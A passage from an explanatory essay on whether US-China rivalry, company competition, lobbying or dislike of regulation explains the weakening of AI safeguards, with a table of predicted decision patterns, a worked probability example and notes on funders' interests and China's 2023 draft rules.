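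The critics have interests too. Abiri works at a Chinese state university, though he criticises Beijing's race rhetoric as well as Washington's. Andrea Miotti, one of Amadori's co-authors, runs a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has close links with Anthropic and funds the centre that employs the article's author.

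That funder has supported both sides of the argument. It gave money to CSET and RAND, two research centres that helped shape the Biden administration's thinking about China, and it also supports a publication that calls the race overstated. A group's funding is therefore a poor guide to its conclusions, but still a good reason to check the group's claims against independent figures, such as measured gaps between models.

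### When rivalry pays for security

Rivalry can also increase funding for security work, as the American budget proposals for CAISI and export controls suggest. Fear of Chinese spies motivates the most demanding plans to protect model weights.

Developers have made the same appeal. Anthropic promised to help maintain American dominance, and in the same submission asked the government to build "robust capabilities to rapidly assess any powerful AI system". OpenAI asked for classified information about threats. A president who thought the United States had no serious rival might have been less willing to provide either.

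Most of this money and effort goes into keeping technology from China or examining what China has built, and much less goes into finding out whether American systems will stay under control. CAISI is a partial exception, because it tests both countries' models. Rivalry seems to affect which security work governments fund as well as how much they spend, and a single budget total would show only the spending.

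### What would tell the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts a different pattern of decisions.

| Main cause | Safeguards should weaken most | Safeguards should survive |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry with China | After strong Chinese releases | Where they prevent theft or China is far behind |
| Competition between companies | After launches by American competitors | Where one rule binds all the competitors |
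| Lobbying | Where companies spend most on it | Where a rule costs large companies little |
| Dislike of regulation | In all fields, including those with no Chinese competitor | Where voters or courts insist on them |

A decision is good evidence for one explanation only if the others make it unlikely. Suppose a president who fears China has a 90 percent chance of scrapping a safety rule, and one who merely dislikes regulation has an 80 percent chance. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, seeing the president scrap the rule raises the probability that fear of China was the cause only from 50 to 53 percent. Now suppose that the first president has a 40 percent chance of ordering a study of how many weeks the rule would cost against China, and the second a 5 percent chance. Finding such a study would raise the probability to 89 percent. (The percentages are invented, but the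 difference between the two kinds of evidence is real.)

Comparing drafts of a rule can help too. In 2023 Chinese regulators removed a general licensing requirement from their draft rules on generative AI, as well as an accuracy requirement that companies could hardly have met. They kept the security assessments and the controls on political content. Abiri attributes these changes to the wish to keep up with the United States, but he admits that the evidence is circumstantial because officials deliberate in secret. Regulators could also have made the same changes because they listened to Chinese companies.

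American records could eventually provide more evidence. Historians understand the missile gap well because the government declassified its estimates, including the disagreements between the services. For AI, the most useful documents would be officials' estimates, written before they dropped a safeguard, of how much delay it caused and how much of the lead it used up. If officials never made such estimates, they may still have feared China, but they cannot have known whether the safeguard was causing them to lose the race.
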